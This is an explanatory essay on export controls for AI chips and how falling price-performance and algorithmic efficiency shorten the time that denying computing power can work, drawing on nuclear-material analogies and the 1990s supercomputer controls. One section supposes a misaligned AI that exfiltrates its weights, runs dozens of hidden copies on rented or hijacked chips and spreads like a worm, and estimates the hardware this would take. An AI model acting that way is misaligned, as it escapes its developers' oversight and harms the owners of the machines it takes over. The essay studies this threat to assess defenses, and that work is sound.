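# Falling chip prices and how long denying access to computing power can work

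## Why computing power is compared to fissile material

Compute is the computing power that trains or runs an AI system, and also the hardware that supplies it. The most capable systems need a lot of compute, and the hardware comes from very few companies, so governments and researchers have come to see controlling chips as a way to influence who can build or run such systems. Compute denial means keeping a state, a group or an AI system from getting enough hardware to do something dangerous.

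Efforts to deny access to computing power are modeled on controls on fissile material. A country without plutonium or enriched uranium cannot build a bomb, however good its physicists are. Chips are also physical objects that are very hard to make. But they improve every year, and programmers keep finding ways to do the same job with fewer calculations, so hardware that a government can withhold today will eventually be too cheap and common to withhold. How long denial works depends a good deal on which capability is at stake and who is seeking it.

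### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions that can run in parallel. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point for comparing them. AI chips are also called accelerators. Another name is GPUs (graphics processing units), because the first ones researchers used for AI were designed for computer graphics.

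To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of text or images through a network and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training takes far more hardware than running one copy of the model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, use an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They assume that an H100, which can do at most 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, reaches 30% of that in practice. Training GPT-4 would then take nearly 19 million chip-hours, or about 7,800 H100s running for 100 days. They estimate that running a single copy of a trained model takes "perhaps only a few dozen chips". Most AI hardware is still used for inference, because companies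 run so many copies for so many customers.

Some developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such an open-weight model and run inference without training a model first.

### Why chips look controllable

Data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone with a file can copy it for free, and nobody can recall the copies. Hardware is easier to control because only one user can occupy a chip at a time, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. Large installations are also hard to hide because they draw so much power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

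Computing power also has a very narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs over 90% of the GPUs in data centers, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected. The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chip manufacturing in 2020. TSMC depends on machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. By comparison, each dual-use good on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

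Chips are also easy to measure, which makes it possible to set a legal threshold. Until 2006 the US government set its export controls on computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. For AI chips it now uses total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers in the calculation. The H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. Multiplying by bit length compensates for the fact that chips process short numbers faster than long ones. A chip that performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers gets the same score, 1,980 × 8 = 15,840.

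Neither unit accounts for price or how many such machines are already in circulation. Below a certain level of performance, computers are too common to control. Export-control specialists call that level the lower bound of controllability. It rises as computers improve, regardless of the threshold set in the regulations.

### The comparison with uranium

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them propose controlling chips much as governments control fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. The bluntest is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), whose goal for hardware is "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

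Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model to enriching uranium. Miners and mills turn ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. An enrichment plant then raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, producing reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, bomb material. In AI, a factory makes chips, and a data center uses them to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, expensive and open to monitoring. The fit is loose in an important way, as Sastry and colleagues admit. A chip processes data, so it resembles a centrifuge in an enrichment plant more than it resembles uranium.

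The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary puts this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% of that isotope). These figures allow for losses in manufacturing. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that they are not minimums, since the US Department of Energy works with 4 kilograms of plutonium. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, critics at the Natural Resources Defense Council wanted the agency to cut its values to about an eighth.

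The amount needed for a bomb is only approximately "fixed by physics", since it also depends on the designers' skill. People can therefore disagree about where to set the threshold, but it hardly changes over time. An account that Moore quotes traces the 25-kilogram figure to the agency's first glossary, in 1980.

Nobody could write a comparable entry for chips. Half the uranium needed for a bomb makes no bomb, but half as many chips can often do the same calculation in about twice the time. Any number would also go out of date, because a dollar of hardware buys more operations per second over time (price-performance) and a given level of AI performance takes fewer operations to reach (algorithmic efficiency). These gains multiply, so if a dollar buys twice as many operations and a task takes half as many, the cost falls to a quarter. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means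 for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* gives the example of training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

### Enrichment got cheaper too

If a chip is a kind of centrifuge, it is fairer to compare chips with enrichment machines than with uranium, which does not improve as chips do. The history of those machines is not very encouraging for anyone who hopes to control chips.

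Making the fissile material is the hardest step towards a bomb, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). Early large enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers that lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. Each stage separates the isotopes by a factor of no more than 1.004, so a plant needs an enormous number of stages. A centrifuge spins the gas instead and achieves a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, so thirty or forty stages are enough to produce weapons-grade uranium.

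A centrifuge plant can be far smaller than a diffusion plant. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), describes both. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak and had forty-four acres under one roof. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run off a single diesel generator and cost, in 2014, as little as $20 million.

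Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. By the formula that Wood and colleagues give, producing one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium takes about 5,400 units if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit and modern centrifuges about 50, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb therefore takes 13.5 million kilowatt-hours by diffusion and 270,000 by centrifuge. Spread over a year, the centrifuge figure is a steady 31 kilowatts, which one diesel generator can supply.

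A bomb still takes 5,400 units of enrichment, even though the cost of each unit has collapsed. With AI, the cost of an operation and the number of operations needed are both falling. Electricity per unit of enrichment fell about fiftyfold with a change of technology that took decades to spread through the industry, while the cost of that image classifier fell about two-hundredfold in four years. The comparison gives only a sense of the speeds, because one figure measures electricity and the other measures the price of a small benchmark. Still, controls on uranium and chips both weaken over time, and the difference is one of degree and speed.

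Kemp argues that nearly all states can build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled imports. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. A country must still be able to run a research program, and Libya, for example, seems to have failed at that. But most countries that developed centrifuges stopped short of a bomb, which Kemp attributes to alliances, trade and international norms. If he is right, the small number of nuclear-armed states is weaker evidence that withholding technology works than it seems, because much of the restraint was political.

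Computing power also differs from fissile material in that someone who steals or downloads a trained model's weights doesn't need the computing power used to train it, only enough hardware to run it. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs the uranium.

### Two targets of denial

Arguments about compute denial often treat two very different adversaries as one. A rival state wants large data centers for years, to train its own leading models, run them across its economy and army, and replace them when they fall behind. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world stock of 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, with a power draw of over 10 gigawatts. At that scale, a few thousand smuggled chips do not make a country a leading AI power.

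Denial of this sort aims to preserve a lead over a rival. Heim and Pilz distinguish two consequences of cheaper compute. The access effect lets more actors reach a given capability over time. The performance effect lets the same spending buy a better model, so the actors with the most money reach higher capabilities than before. A government that only wants to keep its rival behind can therefore tolerate the access effect for quite some time. The bigger problem is that the rival may learn to make its own chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which argues against the whole analogy, calls the present dominance of a few firms temporary and predicts that Chinese companies could replicate it, especially since export controls give them an incentive to try.

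The other adversary is a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If it copied its own weights out of the company's computers, it would need hardware to run copies of itself, do research and perhaps train a successor. Running copies may take little hardware, since the developer has already done the training. If each copy needs three dozen chips, 1,500 H100s, or one ten-thousandth of the world's stock, would run about forty copies. The system could spread these copies across several buildings, renting chips under a false name or breaking into other people's machines. Sastry and colleagues raise the possibility of a model that spreads through networks like a computer worm, and they concede that controls on compute cannot reliably reach small deployments. But they also note that owners can expel an intruder once they detect it, so stolen compute may not last.

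Research and training need more hardware. Training a successor on the scale of GPT-4 would take those 7,800 chips 100 days, at least with the methods of 2023, and that many chips are much harder to hide. The "few dozen chips" figure is a rough estimate from February 2024 and could be too high or too low for newer models. It is also not obvious that forty copies of any system could do great harm. The hardware a misaligned system would need to be dangerous might fit in a few server racks or might fill a data center, and denying it access would be much harder if a few racks were enough.

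It seems clear that the access effect weakens efforts to deny computing power to an escaped system much more than efforts to deny it to a rival state. A rival state has to keep up with an advancing frontier, but an escaped system only has to get past some fixed level of capability, and the hardware for any fixed level gets cheaper every year. The political restraints that Kemp credits with holding back so many states would not obviously work on an escaped system either. The performance effect helps only indirectly, if the owners of the largest data centers use their better models for defense. Heim and Pilz think that could work in cybersecurity, where a stronger model might find vulnerabilities before a weaker one exploits them. They are less hopeful about biology, where attack may be much easier than defense.

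## The theory: when a performance threshold stops working

The US government had to decide which computers were too common to control long before it worried about AI chips. In the early 1990s it restricted exports of supercomputers, and makers of engineering workstations began to find that their products met the legal definition of a supercomputer. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) tried to work out where to set the performance threshold for export controls, and whether to have one at all. The Departments of Commerce and Defense had commissioned the study from Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), and the researchers had about three months to do it. Their method still works for AI chips, except that the amount of computing a dangerous task needs probably falls much faster now than they had to allow for.

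### Three premises and two bounds

Controls on computers make sense, Goodman and colleagues argued, only if three things are true:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need a powerful computer. Without one, nobody can solve them, or can solve them only badly.
2. Hostile countries have the scientific and military means to make use of the answers.
3. Something about powerful computers makes it possible to control who gets them.

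There is no reason to control exports of powerful computers if nothing dangerous requires them or no adversary could use the results. A supercomputer that can design an advanced fighter is of little use to a country that can't build the aircraft. Even when there is a good reason for export controls, they won't work if governments have no way to control the computers.

All of this can be true one year and false a few years later, so Goodman and colleagues charted computer performance over time. One line on the chart, the lower bound of controllability, rises steadily. It shows the performance of the most powerful computer that anyone can get despite the controls, or of the best one a hostile country can build itself, if that is more powerful.

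Dangerous applications hang from the top of the chart like stalactites, and the tip of each one marks the least powerful computer that can run it. The tips move down over the years because programmers find ways to get the same result with fewer calculations. They don't move back up, because once someone has solved a problem of a given size on a given machine, anyone with a comparable machine can solve it again. The upper bound is the lowest tip still above the rising line.

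A threshold works if it lies between the two bounds. If regulators set it below the lower bound, they try to control machines that anyone can buy, which burdens exporters and damages the credibility of the whole system. If they set it above the upper bound, they allow the export of computers powerful enough for the least demanding dangerous application. When the lower bound rises to meet the upper bound, governments can no longer deny that application to anyone, and the upper bound moves up to the computing power that the next application needs. Controls no longer serve a purpose when no dangerous application needs more computing power than the lower bound.

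Goodman and colleagues found that by 1995 governments could no longer control the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon. Better machines still helped with more advanced designs and with simulating explosions. But the strongest remaining case for controls came from newer military uses that needed a lot of computing in a small box, such as processing radar images on board an aircraft or analyzing sound from underwater sensors. New applications that need the most powerful computers also keep appearing as those computers improve, so controls can last beyond their original purpose. Goodman and colleagues weren't sure that the new purposes were worth the trouble.

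To find the tips, they asked the people who ran each application what the smallest adequate computer would be. The answer often depended on a deadline. A codebreaker might need to find a key within 24 hours, and with half the computing power he would find it a day late, when it may be useless. Training an AI model has no such deadline. A model that takes a year to train instead of six months is just as capable when it is finished, although its owner's rivals have had more time to get ahead. The tip for a dangerous AI system is therefore rather imprecise, because a patient developer can make do with less hardware than the usual figure.

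The applications may also leave no obvious gap for a threshold. According to BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, a government review a few years after the Stanford study found military applications across a range of performance levels, and the security agencies could find no definitive line between those levels. In that case the upper bound is always just above the lower one, and every increase in the threshold makes computers available for some military application. In 1998 a follow-up study, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. It was getting hard to find applications that were extremely important, within an adversary's reach and dependent on computers that governments could still control.

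The method also requires a single number for each computer, and MTOPS measured little besides arithmetic speed. In a NASA test that Goodman and colleagues cite, just over half the programs in a standard set were too big to run on any of the workstations tested, however fast their processors were. TPP, the current unit for AI chips, also measures little besides arithmetic speed.

### What makes a computer uncontrollable

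The lower bound depends on how companies make and sell computers as well as on how fast the machines are. A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. The companies that Goodman and colleagues asked put the limit anywhere from about 200 to several thousand. Small computers are harder to control than large ones because they are easy to move and need no special room or liquid cooling. Cray and other makers of the largest systems usually sold directly to the customer, while workstations went through dealers and resellers, so no single company could follow a workstation from the factory to its user.

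Scalability, the ease with which an owner can add processors, caused the most trouble for a performance threshold. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a computer with two processors for $128,000 and a version with eighteen for $1.2 million. A buyer could get a small system below the threshold, then plug in more processor boards without a visit from the company. With the largest systems, the manufacturer's own technicians did the upgrades, and they would notice if a machine had grown or moved. The low starting price also widened the market, since many universities and corporate departments could spend up to about half a million dollars on their own authority, so there were more machines to track.

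A new model becomes uncontrollable only some time after it first ships, because sales take time to build up and used machines take time to reach the second-hand market. Goodman and colleagues counted a system as uncontrollable two years after its first shipment. They acknowledged that one year might be more accurate for some models, because workstation makers often made 70–90% of a model's lifetime sales in the first two years. Under the one-year estimate, any threshold expires a year sooner.

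By these tests, a single AI chip looks hopeless to control because it is small, sells in huge numbers, and is designed to work alongside others. A data center with 20,000 of them looks easy to control, but systems between those sizes are less clear. Goodman and colleagues faced much the same problem with clusters, groups of workstations that share a job over a network. A cluster is uncontrollable if every part of it is. But ordinary networks were ten to a hundred times worse than the links inside a supercomputer, so clusters did well when each workstation could work on its own piece of the job and badly on problems like weather prediction, where the processors have to keep exchanging results. Goodman and colleagues therefore did not use clusters to set the lower bound.

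The same division probably matters for AI. Training a large model spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so slow connections delay training. Separate copies of a finished model can work with much less communication. A lot of scattered hardware that is useless for training may therefore be good enough for inference, which would make it harder to deny an escaped system the chips it needs.

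*Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, sharply criticized the 1995 estimate of the lower bound. Goodman and colleagues had called machines uncontrollable when controlling them would cost too much, but they had never calculated the cost. Their limit of somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines is also very vague. The auditors added that the study covered only American uses of supercomputers, although its task included assessing what hostile countries could do with them. Scientists at the Department of Energy's laboratories and other officials had already gathered information on how such countries could use supercomputers to design nuclear weapons, but the government did not use it when it relaxed the controls in 1996. The auditors also asked government agencies whether hostile countries had secretly upgraded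 American computers beyond the permitted level, and the agencies had no evidence of it.

That last finding is weak, since inspectors usually checked only that a computer was where it should be, and China did not allow even that until 1998. But GAO was right that the lower bound was a judgment, not a measurement. Goodman and colleagues had already said that controllability is a matter of degree. A buyer who gets around the controls may still pay more, wait longer and do without technical support, though these disadvantages shrink gradually as the machines become common.

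### Why the biggest spenders get there first

Goodman and colleagues expected a performance threshold to stop working mainly because the line would rise, while the tips would fall only slowly. With AI, both can move fast. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines the two movements in a simple model of how spending produces AI performance.

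An investment of i dollars buys b operations, so b = fₕ(i), where fₕ represents the price-performance of hardware. A training run of b operations produces a model with performance p = fₐ(b), where fₐ represents algorithmic efficiency. Therefore, p = fₐ(fₕ(i)). Performance here is directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Both functions improve over time, so the same investment yields a better model each year.

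On a graph of performance against investment, the curve rises, and next year's curve lies above and to the left of this year's. The shift to the left means that a given level of performance takes less investment, which is the access effect, and the shift upward means that a given investment yields better performance, which is the performance effect. Both effects come from the same movement of the curve, so a government can't easily have better models without wider access.

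Suppose that a dangerous capability appears once a model reaches a certain performance, and that reaching it costs $400 million today but the cost halves every year. (The figures are invented.) A company that spends $100 million on each model gets there in two years. A developer that spends $1 million gets there after 8.6 years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 after 15.3. By the time the $1 million developer arrives, the company's $100 million buys as much as $40 billion would today. The company reaches the capability first because its larger budget always buys a better-performing model.

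The 6.6-year gap between the big company and the $1 million developer depends only on the ratio of their budgets, here 100 to 1, and on how fast costs fall. Pilz and colleagues see this gap as a warning period. They want large developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and tell governments what they find, so that governments can prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

The basic model assumes, for simplicity, that budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and nobody can use a model they didn't train themselves. But the largest developers have raised their spending much faster than everyone else. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. The largest developers also keep some of their best methods secret. Both practices widen their lead. Published or stolen weights narrow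 it and can shrink the warning period to almost nothing.

The warning can fail in other ways. Capabilities may emerge abruptly even when performance improves smoothly, and a developer may not notice a dangerous one until the public has the model. Some dangers may not require a large model. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues note that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. With such a tool, a small laboratory could reach a dangerous capability before the large developers do.

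### Absolute and relative dangers

Some capabilities might be enough to do great harm regardless of what anyone else can do. For example, personal computers are adequate for designing a crude nuclear bomb, according to a Department of Energy study that GAO describes, so America's lead in supercomputers makes no difference. Once the computing power needed for an absolute danger like this becomes affordable, no control on hardware can reverse that. Denying access to compute can only delay the danger, and the value of the delay depends on what people do with it.

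Other dangers are relative, because the harm depends on how far ahead the defender is. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a tiny speed advantage can win most of the profit. Competition between armies or intelligence agencies is probably similar in part. Cheaper computing power gives neither side an advantage if both get it, and the same is true of better algorithms. But if controls leave the attacker stuck with today's chips, and both sides spend the same amount, the defender's lead grows each year by the same factor as chips improve. The regulator can even raise the threshold every year, as long as the attacker stays far enough behind.

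Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, estimated that if the threshold stayed where it was and the controls worked perfectly, training on permitted chips would cost about ten times as much by 2027 for developers, such as those in China, who could not buy better ones. Yet Scharre expected these developers to match any given frontier model only two to three years late. The two estimates are consistent because better algorithms were then halving the computing power needed for a given performance every eight or nine months, and making up a factor of ten takes 3.3 halvings, or 27 to 30 months. The tenfold cost advantage matters a lot if the danger depends on how far these developers are behind the frontier, but if it depends on their reaching a fixed level of capability, the controls delay it by only two or three years.

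A lead can also stop being useful. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer who spends more on the problem gains almost nothing, and everyone else catches up. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. At that point, a large data center helps a defender only by letting it run more copies of an equally good model.

An escaped AI system could be dangerous in both ways. It might need only a fixed level of ability to survive and copy itself, but far more to defeat people who have better models and more hardware. Denying it compute would stop preventing the first much sooner than the second.

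### A formula for shelf life

For an absolute danger it is possible to calculate the shelf life, the time until the necessary hardware is too cheap and common to withhold. Let C be the cost today of the hardware that the capability needs, and B the largest purchase that goes unnoticed. Let h be the factor by which price-performance improves each year, and a the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves. After one year the hardware costs C / (h × a), and after T years it costs C / (h × a)^T. The shelf life ends when this cost has fallen to B, so

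C / (h × a)^T = B

and therefore

T = ln(C/B) / ln(h × a).

This is the 1995 chart in dollars. The lower bound is the computing power that B buys, which rises by a factor of h each year. The tip of the stalactite is the computing power that the capability needs, which falls by a factor of a each year. The gap between them, measured as a ratio, shrinks by a factor of h × a each year.

If a capability needs $26 million of hardware today and nobody notices purchases of up to $100,000, the cost has to fall by a factor of 260 before someone can acquire the capability unnoticed. If a dollar buys 49% more operations each year (h = 1.49) and algorithms do not improve (a = 1), this takes T = ln 260 / ln 1.49 = 13.9 years. If better algorithms also cut the number of operations needed by a factor of six each year (a = 6), then h × a = 8.94 and T falls to 2.5 years.

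All four inputs are illustrative. The value of h is close to the doubling every two years that Pilz and colleagues cite for GPUs, while a = 6 is well above the 2.5 to 2.8 that Scharre's halving times imply. The table gives the shelf life in years for other values of a and B, with C and h unchanged.

| Yearly gain from algorithms (a) | B = $10,000 | B = $100,000 | B = $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
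| 1 | 19.7 | 13.9 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Algorithmic progress (a) affects a threshold's shelf life far more than customs enforcement can. Detecting purchases a tenth as large adds 5.8 years without algorithmic progress (a = 1), but only about one year at a = 6. Smugglers' prices make even less difference. If a buyer has to pay double on the black market, the shelf life grows by 1.7 years at a = 1 and by four months at a = 6. Regulators could also easily overestimate how well they detect purchases, since ten front companies that each spend $100,000 unnoticed amount to a B of $1 million.

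Scharre made a similar calculation in 2024 and found that the cost of training a model of any given capability was falling about a thousandfold in five years. That makes h × a about 4, and at this rate the 260-fold fall in the example takes four years.

These rates are for training and may not hold for inference, which is what an escaped system that already has its own weights would need first. When someone finds a way to train an equally good model with less computing power, the old model still takes as much to run as before. To reduce that amount, the system would have to find a more efficient way to run itself or move to a smaller model of the same ability. However, running a copy takes much less hardware than training does. If C is already below B, the formula gives a negative number, meaning the shelf life is over.

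Having few chips might also lower a, because researchers need computing power to invent and test better algorithms. Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing power went into developing each of 36 innovations in the training of the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He concluded that caps on compute alone, even caps as tight as eight H100s, would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. So denying access to computing power is unlikely to lower a much. Secrecy might lower it more, since leading companies have begun to withhold their methods, and an outsider who can't copy them has a lower a than they do.

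Constant rates are the most doubtful assumption, particularly over 13.9 years. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defends the use of training compute in regulation, describes the effect of better algorithms as gradual. But at sixfold a year, the requirement falls to a thirty-sixth of its original level after two years. Progress is also uneven. Pilz and colleagues point out in the 2025 version of their paper that algorithmic gains usually come as separate inventions. An invention that cut the necessary operations tenfold would shorten the shelf life by about a year if costs were otherwise falling at the a = 6 rate, and by almost six years if only the hardware were improving.

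## How fast chips get cheaper per operation

The examples above assumed that a dollar of hardware buys 49% more operations per second each year. That rate comes from Epoch AI's analysis of the AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025. An older study of GPUs released over a fifteen-year period found a rate of only 33%. In 2026, the rent for an H100 rose.

The difference between these rates matters less when algorithms improve quickly. Without algorithmic progress, the 260-fold fall in cost from the earlier example takes 19.7 years at 33% a year and 13.9 years at 49%. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, it takes 2.7 years at the lower rate and 2.5 at the higher. Hardware prices therefore matter most when better algorithms help little, as with an escaped system that already has its weights.

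### Two ways to measure price-performance

In the older study, from 2022, Epoch AI merged two existing datasets and kept 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released from 2006 to 2021. It divided each GPU's peak speed on 32-bit numbers by its price and fitted an exponential trend, which showed price-performance doubling every 2.46 years. Every GPU model counted equally, regardless of sales.

Price-performance improved faster among the 26 GPUs in the dataset that researchers had used for well-known AI models, doubling every 2.07 years. Epoch AI warned against making much of this, because the sample was small and laboratories may have moved to better GPUs as their budgets grew. The GPUs with the best price-performance in each month improved more slowly than the rest. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, had claimed that GPU performance improved 25-fold every five years, or doubled every 1.1 years.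 Nothing in the data came close to that rate.

The newer analysis measures how much computing power the average dollar bought. For 24 AI chip models, Epoch AI added up the total processing performance (TPP) of all the units sold in each quarter and divided it by what buyers spent on them. Models that sold more units therefore count for more. Most AI chips have no list price, so Epoch AI estimated actual prices from reported deals, order values and executives' statements, and adjusted them for inflation.

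| Series | Number of chips | Speed measured in | Doubling time in years (margin of error) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 | 470 | 32-bit operations | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 33% |
| GPUs used in AI research | 26 | 32-bit operations | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 40% |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 32-bit operations | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 26% |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 24 | TPP | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) | 49% |

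The margins are 95% intervals for the first three rows and a 90% interval for the last. The interval in the last row corresponds to growth of 36% to 66% a year. The 260-fold fall takes 18 years at 36% and 11 years at 66%.

Progress may not have sped up between the two studies. The ranges for GPUs used in AI research and for AI chips sold overlap a great deal, and the studies measure different things. Designers of AI chips focus mostly on fast arithmetic with numbers shorter than 32 bits, which a 32-bit measure misses. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, a chart based on Epoch's hardware data, also measures only 32-bit performance, and according to its notes, real performance in AI training may be higher.

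Weighting by sales has its own drawback because it includes prices that no outside buyer could get. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so the analysis counts those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. At those prices, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought almost six times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. Most of the spending went to Nvidia, though, so the average stays fairly close to what an ordinary buyer would pay.

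### Growth in jumps

Progress averaged 49% a year but was very uneven from quarter to quarter. The table shows the performance per dollar of all the AI chips sold in each quarter, calculated from Epoch AI's data, with an H100 at its 2025 price as 1. It also shows the share of spending that went to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
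|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Spring 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Late 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Spring 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Late 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Performance per dollar grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Data from the first period alone would have suggested that chips had almost stopped getting cheaper. The average for the whole period also depends somewhat on the method. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, or 40% a year, but the trend line gives 49% because the series is flat at the start and steep at the end. A small part of the later increase came from buyers in China who stopped buying the H20, a poor-value chip that Nvidia had slowed down to meet export rules. Without the H20, performance per dollar would have risen 2.2-fold from spring 2024 to late 2025 instead of 2.4-fold.

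A chip already on sale hardly gets cheaper. Epoch AI put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Nearly all progress comes from new models, so a buyer who can get only old ones falls behind the trend. A control that looks stable for a year and a half can also lose half its value in the following year. The jump in performance per dollar from Blackwell was nearly over by late 2025, with a rise of only about 2% or 3% in the last quarter. The next generation, Vera Rubin, began shipping in volume in 2026. Nvidia plans to follow it with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

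### Gains that happen only once

AI developers used to calculate mostly with 32-bit numbers. They moved to 16 bits, then to 8, and now increasingly to 4. Each halving lets a chip do about twice as many operations per second, because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. Going from 32 bits to 4 therefore makes the arithmetic about eight times as fast, provided the model still works with such imprecise numbers. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1, and a 1-bit number can take only two values.

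Both of Epoch's studies leave out most of the gain from using shorter numbers. The older one measured only 32-bit performance, and the newer one used TPP, which compensates for shorter numbers by multiplying speed by bit length. The measured rates are therefore a better guide to the future, but they understate how much cheaper AI calculations became in the past. TPP doesn't remove the effect completely. If a chip is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, its TPP is 50% higher with 4-bit numbers.

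Earlier estimates show that the choice of number format can matter a lot. Epoch AI reviews a 2019 analysis by Bergal, which found that GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit numbers and every 1.8 years for 16-bit numbers with multiplication and addition fused into a single step. Over six years, the slower rate gives a 2.6-fold gain and the faster rate a tenfold one. But the faster rate is based on only nine data points, and Epoch found no significant difference between 16-bit and 32-bit trends in its own, larger sample.

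Better manufacturing and chip design produce lasting gains, which have also been large. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the TPP. Epoch AI calculates that this makes it 37 times as cost-effective, which works out to a doubling every 1.7 years. Two chips are a small sample, but the match with the recent trend suggests that the 49% annual improvement is more than a short burst.

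Competition may bring another one-off fall in prices. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* gives a gross margin of 74.8%, so Nvidia's products cost it about a quarter of what it charges. Selling at cost would cut prices fourfold, equivalent to 3.5 years of progress at 49% a year, but prices won't fall that far because Nvidia also has to pay for research. A price war that halved prices would shorten the time a control works by 1.7 years, even if the chips didn't improve.

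### What peak performance leaves out

The speeds in all these studies come from specification sheets, which list how fast a chip would run if its arithmetic circuits were never idle. In practice they are often idle, so Sastry and colleagues assumed that an H100 reaches only 30% of its peak speed when training GPT-4.

A chip's arithmetic units often sit idle while data arrives from memory. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read the language model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 60 billion bytes and the chip can read 3 trillion bytes per second, it can go through them at most 50 times per second, however fast its arithmetic is. Operators get around this partly by serving many users in one pass. If the weights don't fit in one chip's memory, the operator must split the model across several chips, and the links between them can become the next bottleneck.

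Newer systems have improved faster at agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks on their own, than their peak speeds suggest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a collection of short analyses, reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of peak performance could do about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier. Although these figures measure capacity rather than cost, they suggest that operations per dollar understate how quickly inference gets cheaper.

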